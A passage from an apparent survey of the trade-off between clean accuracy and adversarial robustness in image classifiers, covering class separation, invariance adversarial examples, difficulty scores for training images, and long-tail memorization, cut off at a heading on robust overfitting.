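If photographs were like the strips, an attacker could turn an image of one class into an image of another, or at least get halfway there. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their datasets, Restricted ImageNet, is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

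| Data set | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |

All of these distances are more than twice the perturbation budget. The SVHN distance excludes three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate pair with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet contains a few similar cases.

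Separation guarantees that a perfect classifier exists, and the proof builds one. For every class $i$, let

$$f(x)_i=\frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible images of that class, and choose the class with the smallest value. An image $x$ of class $y$ has $f(x)_y=0$ and $f(x)_j\geq 2$ for every other class $j$. An attack of size at most $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so it changes each value by at most 1. The value for $y$ can rise to 1 and the others can fall to 1, so none of them drops below it. In the units of CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is about 54/255 away. An attack of 8/255 on a cat moves it at most 8 from the cats and leaves it at least 46 from everything else.

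The proof relies on $f$ changing slowly. A function is locally Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, within a given radius of $x$, no output changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. Here $L=1/r$. A network whose scores are this smooth around an image is robust there if the correct class leads by a wide enough margin.

Nobody can compute this classifier for photographs, because it needs the distance to every possible cat picture, and a training set contains only some of them. A new picture of a cat may well be closer in pixel values to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat.

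The measurements are also weaker evidence about the distribution than they seem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and that unseen images might be closer together. A sample drawn from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the theorem caps the robust accuracy of every classifier under that model. With 50,000 examples and the numbers used earlier (10,000 weak features with a standard deviation of 1, and a budget of 0.06), any two examples from opposite classes are practically certain to differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over sixty times the budget. This is because the largest of several thousand differences is nearly always large, even when the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues correctly reply that the model is not separated, because a normal distribution has no outer limit, but no sample of realistic size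 would reveal this. The human observer is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier of photographs exists.

Yang and colleagues then examined the networks that training produces in practice. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results under a ten-step PGD attack. The Lipschitz column averages, over test images, the steepest change in the network's outputs that they could find within the budget. Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients without training on attacked images, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training.

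| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Robust, training set | Robust, test set | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

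The adversarially trained network classified nearly all of its training images correctly without an attack and 93.5% of them correctly under attack, so accuracy and robustness hardly conflicted on those images. The conflict appeared on new images, where robust accuracy was 50 percentage points lower. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that robust classifiers that generalize well are hard to learn.

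Smoothness alone doesn't explain the differences. Gradient regularization produced a network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but with half the robust accuracy. Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalization, raised both the clean and robust test accuracy of the TRADES network. The gains were larger on SVHN, where, with a weight of 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Such results are the best support for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off comes from current training methods. But on CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of any robust network they trained was still about 7 points below that of ordinary training, so most of the gap remained even with dropout.

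More recent theory does not assume a gap between classes. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the boundary that minimizes clean error with the one that minimizes robust error. The clean-error boundary is that of the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every point. They assume two classes whose densities vary continuously and cross cleanly at the boundary, unlimited data, and a classifier whose boundary can take any shape. Under these assumptions, the robust boundary lies within a constant times $\epsilon$ of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners. The strip example does not contradict this, because its strips narrow as the budget shrinks, whereas the theorem keeps the distribution fixed.

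For photographs, the guarantee is mostly theoretical. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but even its less demanding case needs roughly $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, that number has nearly 7,000 digits, ignoring constants. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of pixel values, so they may need far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

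### How a correct example can raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a shortage of data. They argue that adding correctly labelled examples can make clean predictions worse even when the usual explanations don't apply, because the labels contain no noise, the best predictor is perfectly robust, and the learner can represent it.

The simplest case has three inputs and a numerical target $y=\theta^\star_1x_1+\theta^\star_2x_2+\theta^\star_3x_3$, with true coefficients $(2, 0, 5)$. The learner must find these coefficients from its data. When several sets of coefficients fit, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, a common way to model the tendency of large networks to find simple solutions.

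1. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$ with target 5. The learner picks $(0,0,5)$. It is wrong about the first coefficient by 2 and right about the other two.
2. Now add the example $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 2. The first two coefficients must add up to 2, and the smallest pair that does so is 1 and 1. The learner picks $(1,1,5)$.
3. The error in the first coefficient has fallen from 2 to 1, but the second coefficient, which was right by luck, is now wrong by 1.

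Whether this is an improvement depends on the test data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the expected squared error falls from 4 to $1+1=2$. If the average square of $x_2$ is 10, the error rises from 4 to $1+10=11$. Writing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the two average squares, Raghunathan and colleagues find that the additional example does harm exactly when

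$$\lambda_2(\theta^\star_1-3\theta^\star_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta^\star_1-\theta^\star_2).$$

With the numbers above, the inequality is $20>6$. The general theorem covers any number of inputs and examples. Let $v$ be the part of the true coefficients that the added data reveal, $w$ the part that stays hidden, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The added data then reduce clean error by $v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v$. The first term can't be negative, but the second can, and it may outweigh the first. Here $v=(1,1,0)$ and $w=(1,-1,0)$, so the reduction is $11-18=-7$, which means clean error rises from 4 to 11. The harm disappears once the examples cover every direction. A third example such as $(1,0,0)$ would let the learner recover the true coefficients exactly.

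The added training example in this case is not a small perturbation of the first. A second illustration, which uses curves, is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, so moving a point slightly along its step leaves the target unchanged. The learner fits a cubic spline, the smoothest curve through its points. With a few points on the staircase, the spline is nearly a straight line and stays close to the true function everywhere. Adversarial training adds slightly shifted copies of each point with the same target. The curve must then run flat past every training point and climb in between. The smoothest curve that does this fits the local detail but goes badly wrong at the ends of the range, where data are scarce.

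Raghunathan and colleagues varied the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images and found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They conclude that the gap might vanish with infinite data, and they use unlabelled images to reduce it. The trend supports this conclusion, but they extrapolate far beyond the 50,000 labelled images available.

It also requires that the classes not overlap. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies networks that infer a classification rule from labelled examples in their input. The data come from normal distributions, which do overlap. The paper proves that, apart from a special case, adversarial training leaves a fixed amount of excess clean error even with unlimited data.

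Photographs probably lie between these two idealizations. According to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-examined. One careless answer may put an image in that group, so the share of truly ambiguous images is presumably much smaller. Even the best classifier will sometimes be wrong about the ambiguous ones, and more data won't help.

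### Budgets that change the true class

All of this assumes that an attack within the budget does not change the image's true class. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 0.5 per pixel would let the attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey. A much smaller budget can turn a 3 into a 5, and a network that still classifies the altered image as a 3 is counted as robust even though its answer is wrong.

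In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an image an invariance adversarial example if it has been altered so that its true class changes but the network's answer does not. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns an image $x$ into one of another class. Pixel distance matches human perception poorly, so there are usually larger changes that leave the class intact, such as a shift in brightness. If the training budget is below $\epsilon^*(x)$, those larger changes may still change the network's answer. If it is above, the network is trained to ignore a change that alters the true class, so no single budget avoids both errors. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always matches the true classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

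They tested this on 100 MNIST images. For each one, a program searched for the closest training digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the image towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

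| Budget on MNIST | Success, automatic | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published network was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any attack of size 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed accuracy against the original labels, which are wrong when an alteration changes the digit people see.

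Robust training made this kind of error more common. Among the digits whose label people had changed at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label to 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it to none. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than ordinary ones.

These results also limit what the distances between classes can show. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice 0.3. By the reasoning of Yang and colleagues, an accurate classifier that is robust at 0.3 therefore exists, at least for the images in the dataset. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in a fifth of the digits using perturbations no larger than 0.3. The measured distances don't account for these altered digits because they are not in the dataset.

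A network can ignore real differences between digits and still be about 99% accurate on unaltered ones. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust" features, which predict the label in a tidy dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is presumably a poor predictor of the class across all the ways people write an 8, but in MNIST, whose digits are centred and straightened, it predicts the class 8 fairly well and remains predictive under attacks of size 0.4.

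On CIFAR-10, the risk that a perturbation changes an image's true class begins at budgets larger than the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and other work in which changes of 32/255 gradually turned images of one class into another. At 8/255, too large a budget is unlikely to explain a loss of 8 or 10 points of clean accuracy. It could matter for a minority of images that are already close to another class, such as a blurred animal a few pixels across. Training at the full budget might then require the model to predict the original label when the altered image no longer supports it.

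### What the choice of training images can change

The four explanations are compatible, and they respond differently to the removal of images.

| Cause | Would unlimited data remove it? | What removing training images can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that overlap or lie too close together | No | Remove contradictory examples from training, but not from the test set |
| Too few images | Yes | Usually make it worse, though removing particular images may help |
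| The training method or the network | Not necessarily | Change what the method has to fit |
| A budget that changes the true class | No | Spare the network some wrong demands in training |

The 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images must weaken the network through the way it fits them, because they are not too close to images with other labels. Adversarial pruning, an older method that Yang and colleagues discuss, removes training examples until examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. With $r$ set to the usual perturbation budget, the measured distances are large enough that this method would remove no images from CIFAR-10 and a few from SVHN.

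Having fewer training images explains why clean accuracy fell, but not why robust accuracy rose. Robust accuracy would be expected to fall too, since poor generalization is its main problem. The three-coefficient example shows that a correct training point can do harm, since removing $(1,1,0)$ lowers the error from 11 back to 4. But that removal improves clean predictions, whereas removing hard images from CIFAR-10 made them worse. In a model by Lee and colleagues, increasing the number of hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples and lowers robust accuracy on them, which matches the observed direction.

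The size of the network might matter too, because it has to fit every training image while its output changes slowly around each one. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that robustness cannot be guaranteed without enough parameters for the number of examples and dimensions. Fewer images should therefore make the task easier. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a general lower bound by which the Lipschitz constant grows at least like $n^{1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, removing a fifth of the images lowers that bound by less than 0.01%. Real networks may be far above the bound, but it gives no reason to expect much from simply having fewer images, so any benefit from deletion would come from which images are removed.

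Researchers who attribute the trade-off to the training method often conclude that hard images should be learned better rather than removed. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) lists several papers that trace the trade-off to hard adversarial examples that networks have not learned well enough. Those papers propose ways to help the network learn such examples, in some cases by using smaller perturbations. Both this approach and removal could be justified if some hard images can be learned with a better method and others can only be memorized.

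In their work on overly robust features, Tramèr and colleagues model tidying a dataset as removing unusual inputs, which strengthens accidental correlations between simple features and labels. Deleting the hardest images may have a similar effect, which would be a further drawback. If the oddly written 8s are removed from the training set, the number of bright pixels predicts the labels of the remaining images better, and a network that relies on it resists attacks well but misclassifies the odd 8s still in the test set. That would lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy, as on CIFAR-10, although Tramèr and colleagues looked for such features only in MNIST.

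## Which images are hard, and why clean accuracy falls without them

Researchers must rank images by difficulty before they can delete the hardest ones. Lee and colleagues ranked images by how often a network misclassified them during training, but researchers also use the loss, a gradient or the distance to the decision boundary. With any of these scores, several kinds of image rank as hard, and probably only some of those kinds contribute much to clean accuracy.

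### Scores for difficulty

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, score images by a network's answers under attack. They train the network adversarially for $T$ epochs, or passes through the training set, and record at each epoch whether it classifies the attacked image correctly. The image's learning stability is the share of epochs in which it does:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t\in\{1,\dots,T\}:\ f(t,\,x+\delta)=y(x)\}\big|$$

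Here $f(t,x+\delta)$ is the network's prediction at epoch $t$ for the perturbed image, and $y(x)$ is the label. Hard images have low stability. One run of 160 epochs can produce at most 161 different stability values, far too few to rank 50,000 images. Dong and colleagues therefore averaged the ranks from ten runs. This gave about 1,600 distinct values, enough to divide CIFAR-10 into ten groups with about 0.6% of images too close to the boundary between neighbouring groups to place reliably.

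Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use the loss instead. (This is a different group from the designers of A³.) They average an image's loss under attack over all epochs, call the result $\bar{L}(x)$, and compare it with that of an image $\tilde{x}$ drawn at random from the same set:

$$d(x)=P\big(\bar{L}(x)<\bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar{L}(x)=\bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

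$d(x)$ is the share of images with a higher average loss than $x$, with ties counting half. It is close to 0 for the hardest images and close to 1 for the easiest. The loss is continuous, so ties are rare and a single run can rank the whole set. Ranking images by the number of wrong answers instead gives nearly the same order, with a correlation of about 0.95. Liu and colleagues needed about six hours on a machine with four graphics cards to train a small network (ResNet-18) adversarially for 200 epochs. At that speed, the ten runs behind the ranking by learning stability would take about two days.

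The error norm, or EL2N score, comes from Paul and colleagues (2021). It is the length of the error vector, $\|p(x)-y\|_2$, where $p(x)$ lists the network's class probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, describe it as an average over a few networks after very short training, so it takes little compute. According to Lee and colleagues, it also approximates the size of an image's loss gradient, and therefore how far one training step on that image would move the weights.

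Jiang and colleagues (2021) measure an image's regularity with a consistency score, the probability that a network gives the image its labelled class after training on random subsets that exclude it. Computing this score requires training many networks. Lee and colleagues report that how quickly a network learns an image correlates strongly with this kind of regularity, so researchers can use a training history as a substitute that requires less computation.

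Two further scores relate difficulty to attacks. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, average the size of the gradient of the loss $l$ with respect to the image over $N$ epochs:

$$\text{AIGN}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x^{\,i}\, l(x,y)\big\|_2$$

A large gradient means a small change to the pixels can change the loss a lot. Computing the score takes one training run, a saved copy of the network from each epoch, and one gradient calculation for each image on each copy.

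Maroto and Frossard use the model margin, the size of the smallest change $r$ for which $f(x+r)\neq f(x)$. Dong and colleagues point out that finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard. The attack DeepFool approximates it by treating the network as linear near the image, stepping to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeating until the predicted class changes. This gives an upper bound on the true distance. The margin needs only one trained network and no training history, which helps when the training set contains millions of generated images that a network may see only once. However, the margin alone can make a mislabelled image look easy, because a network may confidently classify the image as what it really shows, which puts it far from the boundary.

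### Two images scored by hand

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and a network gives two cat pictures these probabilities of being a cat:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cat | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Hard cat | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the probabilities are the same with and without an attack and that the network is linear with a weight vector of length 1. The answer is right when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens in five epochs for the easy cat and two for the hard one. The loss, $-\ln p$, averages 0.11 for the easy cat and 0.84 for the hard one. If these two pictures are the whole set, the easy cat has a lower loss than the other picture and ties with itself, so $d(x)=0.5+0.5\times 0.5=0.75$.

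After the first epoch, the easy cat's error vector is $(0.7,\,0.3)-(1,\,0)=(-0.3,\,0.3)$, which has length 0.42. For this network the gradient norm is $1-p$, and the margin is the absolute value of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Score | Easy cat | Hard cat | Hard images score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning stability | 1.00 | 0.40 | low | ten adversarial training runs |
| Rank by loss, $d(x)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | low | one adversarial training run |
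| Error norm, epoch 1 | 0.42 | 0.99 | high | a few very short training runs |
| Average input gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.54 | high | one training run, then a gradient per image and epoch |
| Model margin, epoch 5 | 4.60 | 0.85 | low | one trained network, then an attack on each image |

The consistency score is missing because this network trained on both pictures. If 98% of networks trained without the easy cat picture classified it correctly, its score would be 0.98.

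### How far the rankings agree

Dong and colleagues ranked images by learning stability and found the rankings consistent across random starts, lengths of training, three adversarial training methods and three network designs. A difficulty score would be of little use if each network ranked the images differently. They also tried the predicted probability of the label, the smallest perturbation that caused an error, and the first epoch in which the network classified the image correctly under attack. All three measures correlated with learning stability but varied more from one training set-up to another.

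Liu and colleagues measured agreement by averaging the difference between two values of $d(x)$ over all images. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 on average. (Liu and colleagues give 0.375, which is too high for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.)

| Rankings compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Two runs of ResNet-18, 200 epochs each | 0.016 |
| ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34, 200 epochs each | 0.030 |
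| Two runs with PGD attacks | 0.086 |
| No attack and PGD attacks | 0.171 |

Changing the network hardly affected the ranking, whereas adding attacks moved the average image by 17% of the list, or about 8,500 places on CIFAR-10. The images that are hard in ordinary training therefore only partly overlap with those that are hard in adversarial training, and the result of a deletion experiment depends on which ranking it uses. Other changes to the images have an even larger effect. Altering the contrast of test images, for example, moved the average image by 32% of the list, almost as much as in an unrelated ranking.

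The result for different networks probably applies to training without attacks. In that comparison, repeated runs of a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs differed by 0.0189, the same figure that Liu and colleagues give elsewhere for unaltered images. With PGD, the difference was more than four times as large. So the broader comparisons by Dong and colleagues are better evidence that rankings carry over between adversarially trained networks.

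### What the hard end contains

Low-scoring and high-scoring images also look different to people. Liu and colleagues found that the easiest images in each class of CIFAR-10 and SVHN closely resemble one another. The hardest images vary much more, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled. Ramesh and colleagues plotted the activations of a network's next-to-last layer for 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard CIFAR-10 images. The easy images formed the core of each class's cluster, and the hard ones lay at the edges, where the classes mix.

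Probably only a small share of the hard images are mislabelled. Dong and colleagues inspected the images with the lowest learning stability and concluded that wrong labels alone did not explain them, and they cite work that found few label errors in the standard data sets. Even if 1% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong, that would be 500 images, a twentieth of the 10,000 that Lee and colleagues removed. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels and trained a network adversarially, and its clean accuracy fell. If most of those labels had already been wrong, replacing them should have made little difference.

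Ambiguous images seem more common. Many of the hardest images that Dong and colleagues show are difficult to identify. After an attack of size 16/255, twice the usual limit, these images take on visible traits of another class. The remaining hard images have correct labels but show something unusual, such as a rare breed or an odd camera angle.

Removing correct but rare images should hurt a network more than removing either of the other two kinds. Ambiguous images are of limited use, since similar images in the test set have no dependable answer, and removing mislabelled ones should do no harm. However, the scores do not separate the three kinds. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that networks tend to memorize everything from the rare end of a distribution. Measured by its effect on its own prediction, a useless or mislabelled image looks the same as one that helps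 with a test image.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues formally that rare images matter. He treats a class as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, but the rare ones, known as the long tail, together make up a substantial share of the data. Feldman assumes that the learner does not know how common each subgroup is, and that it cannot classify some subgroups reliably until it has seen an example from them.

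For example, a dataset might have 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images, and 1,000 rare subgroups that each account for one image in 50,000 on average.

1. By chance, about 368 of these subgroups appear exactly once in the training set, 184 appear twice and 368 do not appear at all.
2. The 368 subgroups that appear once supply about 74 test images between them, because each has an expected 0.2.
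3. Suppose that a network classifies 10% of a subgroup's test images correctly if it has not learned the single training example, and 80% if it has. Learning all 368 examples then gains about 52 test images, or 0.5 percentage points of clean accuracy.
4. Now add 400 outliers to the training set, images so odd that nothing like them appears in the test set. Memorizing their labels gains nothing.

The training set now has 768 images that resemble no others in it, and the learner cannot determine which will be useful. It has to memorize all 768 labels to classify the 52 test images correctly. Someone who prunes the training set faces the same problem. Deleting all 768 images shrinks the set by only 1.5% but loses the half point of accuracy, while deleting 768 random images would remove only about six of the useful ones. If the difficulty score also classes as hard both images in each subgroup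 that appears twice, deleting those images causes about 26 more test errors.

Feldman proves a general lower bound:

$$\text{error}\ \geq\ \text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong})$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected share of the data that belongs to a subgroup, given that the subgroup appears exactly once among the $n$ training examples. In the small case it would be $1/n$ without the outliers. Feldman also works out the case of a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A learner that guessed the labels of these examples at random from ten classes would get nine-tenths of them wrong and add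 $0.17\times 0.9\times 0.47$, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. Even the best learner would err about 15% of the time, because many subgroups in the test set never appear in training.

Memorizing a wrong label can also make sense. If an image is the only one of its kind and labels are usually right, the given label is the best available guess. But if a mislabelled image belongs to a common subgroup, the model can learn the correct label from the other examples, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. A good pruning score would rank these images first for removal.

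The argument assumes that the data has many rare subgroups that the learner can't infer from the common ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, questions how far such theoretical settings apply to typical data sets and warns that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a network may be able to combine features it memorized from separate rare examples, which would make those examples useful beyond their own subgroups.

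Feldman cites indirect evidence from training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much any single example can affect a network, which leaves little room for memorization. In one set of experiments, such a method reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN. These methods also add random noise, so limited memorization does not explain the whole drop.

### Measuring what memorized images contribute

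Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument more directly. They define how strongly a training procedure memorizes image $i$ of a training set $S$ by comparing networks trained with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid h\text{ trained on }S\big]-P\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid h\text{ trained on }S\text{ without }i\big]$$

The influence of image $i$ on a test image is the same difference, computed for the test image and its label instead of $x_i$ and $y_i$. Memorization is thus an image's influence on itself. Estimating memorization one image at a time, with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes on the order of 100 training runs per image, or about 5 million runs for 50,000 images.

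Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the data, using 4,000 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. This let them use every network to estimate the memorization of every image. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, each image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and absent from that of about 1,200. If 98% of the networks trained on an image classified it correctly, and 20% of the others did, its estimated memorization would be the difference, 0.78. The 20% is also the image's consistency score, which is usually close to one minus the memorization value because networks fit nearly all of their training images.

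On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Memorized images therefore contribute more to accuracy than average, as the theory predicts, but removing a random 32% of the images would have caused most of the drop. Some of the roughly 400,000 memorized images probably contributed nothing.

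The effects on individual test images support the long-tail argument better. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization value of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs the two images looked alike, as expected if they come from the same rare subgroup.

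Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, which has little variety and many examples per class. On CIFAR-100, different network designs tended to memorize the same images. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, their method failed to detect memorized images, so most memorization happens in the earlier layers. They may have somewhat overestimated the number of memorized images, because when a random 70% of the data leaves out an image, it often leaves out the most similar images too.

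### Pruning without attacks

In several experiments with ordinary training, hard images contributed more to accuracy than easy ones. Maroto and Frossard report that Paul and colleagues could remove up to half of CIFAR-10, starting with the images with the lowest error norms, without losing accuracy. Dong and colleagues cite similar results from Toneva and colleagues (2019), who counted how often a network forgets an image by misclassifying it after classifying it correctly. Removing the least forgettable images largely preserved accuracy. When Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half by learning stability, ordinary training on the hard half gave higher clean accuracy than training on the easy half.

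The same seems to hold for clean accuracy after adversarial training. Removing the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images barely changed the clean accuracy of Lee and colleagues' network, from 87.19% to 87.27%, whereas removing the 10,000 hardest lowered it by about 2.5 points. Easy images resemble one another, so the network can learn from the remaining ones what it would have learned from those removed. This works only up to a point. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) finds that in some cases up to 90% of the uninformative examples can be removed without harm, but that some of them become highly informative once certain others are gone.

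Hard examples can help even when there are no rare subgroups. Maroto and Frossard repeated an experiment by Sorscher and colleagues (2022) in which a fixed linear rule labels random inputs and a linear classifier learns it. The data has no rare subgroups or wrong labels, and the hard examples are the ones closest to the boundary. When the number of examples was more than twice the number of features, removing the easiest gave better results than keeping everything, because examples near the boundary show most precisely where it runs. With fewer examples, removing the hardest worked better, because the classifier could overfit to the few examples near the boundary, and the easy ones were more useful for finding the boundary's general direction.

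Lee and colleagues found that ordinary training on only the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images gave 78.46% clean accuracy, while training on only the 10,000 hardest gave 77.60%. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, which used 25,000 images, the hard set did better. The size of the training set may explain the change, but the two experiments also used different difficulty scores.

Other evidence favours removing some of the hardest images. Lee and colleagues report that Paul and colleagues found images with high error norms generally important for accuracy, but that removing some of the images with the highest norms improved it. This is likely because mislabelled images and outliers should produce the largest errors. Removing the hardest images first could therefore raise clean accuracy initially, then lower it once useful rare images are removed too.

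Timing may matter as well. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, then removed the hard images. Among ordinarily trained networks, clean accuracy was slightly higher than with continued training on all the images. By epoch 100, the networks had learned from the hard images, and in the remaining epochs they would mostly have fitted those images' labels more closely. The result supports removing hard images late in training, but it does not show that a network could do without them from the start.

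*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) presents a more serious challenge. In its ResNet50 experiment on ImageNet, removing the images with the lowest self-influence lowered accuracy more than removing those with the highest. Feldman and Zhang's results would suggest the opposite if self-influence measured the same thing as memorization. But influence functions estimate the effect of removing an image without retraining the network, and the images with the highest estimates looked hard to recognize or possibly mislabelled. The two methods may therefore rank different images highest. Until someone compares the rankings directly, the claim that hard images matter most for clean accuracy is better supported for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

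### Who bears the loss

Average accuracy can fall slightly while accuracy on some kinds of image falls sharply. In the numerical case above, deleting the one-off images lowered overall accuracy by half a point but reduced accuracy on the affected subgroups from 80% to 10%. Feldman uses the same reasoning to explain earlier findings that privacy protection and network compression, both of which limit memorization, reduce accuracy more on rare subgroups than on common ones. Deleting the examples outright should have a similar effect.

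Removing hard images can also shrink some classes more than others. If a single ranking of all CIFAR-10 training images placed 2,000 cats and only 400 trucks among the 10,000 hardest, deleting those 10,000 would leave 3,000 cats and 4,600 trucks. The network would see fewer cats, lose the most unusual ones, and learn that "cat" is a less common answer. Liu and colleagues avoid this imbalance by ranking images within each class, so their 10,000 hardest images include 1,000 from every class. Dong and colleagues also balance the classes in their two halves.

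Balancing the classes does not protect rare subgroups within them. If long-haired cats make up 1% of all cats, CIFAR-10 has about 50 of them, and a subgroup with the same share of a 500-image class in CIFAR-100 would have about five images. Removing the hardest fifth of the class could eliminate the whole subgroup. Because the images are labeled only by class, the accuracy for each class would not show which subgroups the network had stopped recognizing.

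## Why hard images weaken adversarially trained classifiers

A network learns about rare kinds of picture from some hard images, so clean accuracy falls when researchers delete them. But training on the hardest images must also do some harm, because robust accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points when Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest from CIFAR-10. This harm appears mostly late in adversarial training.

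### Robust overfitting

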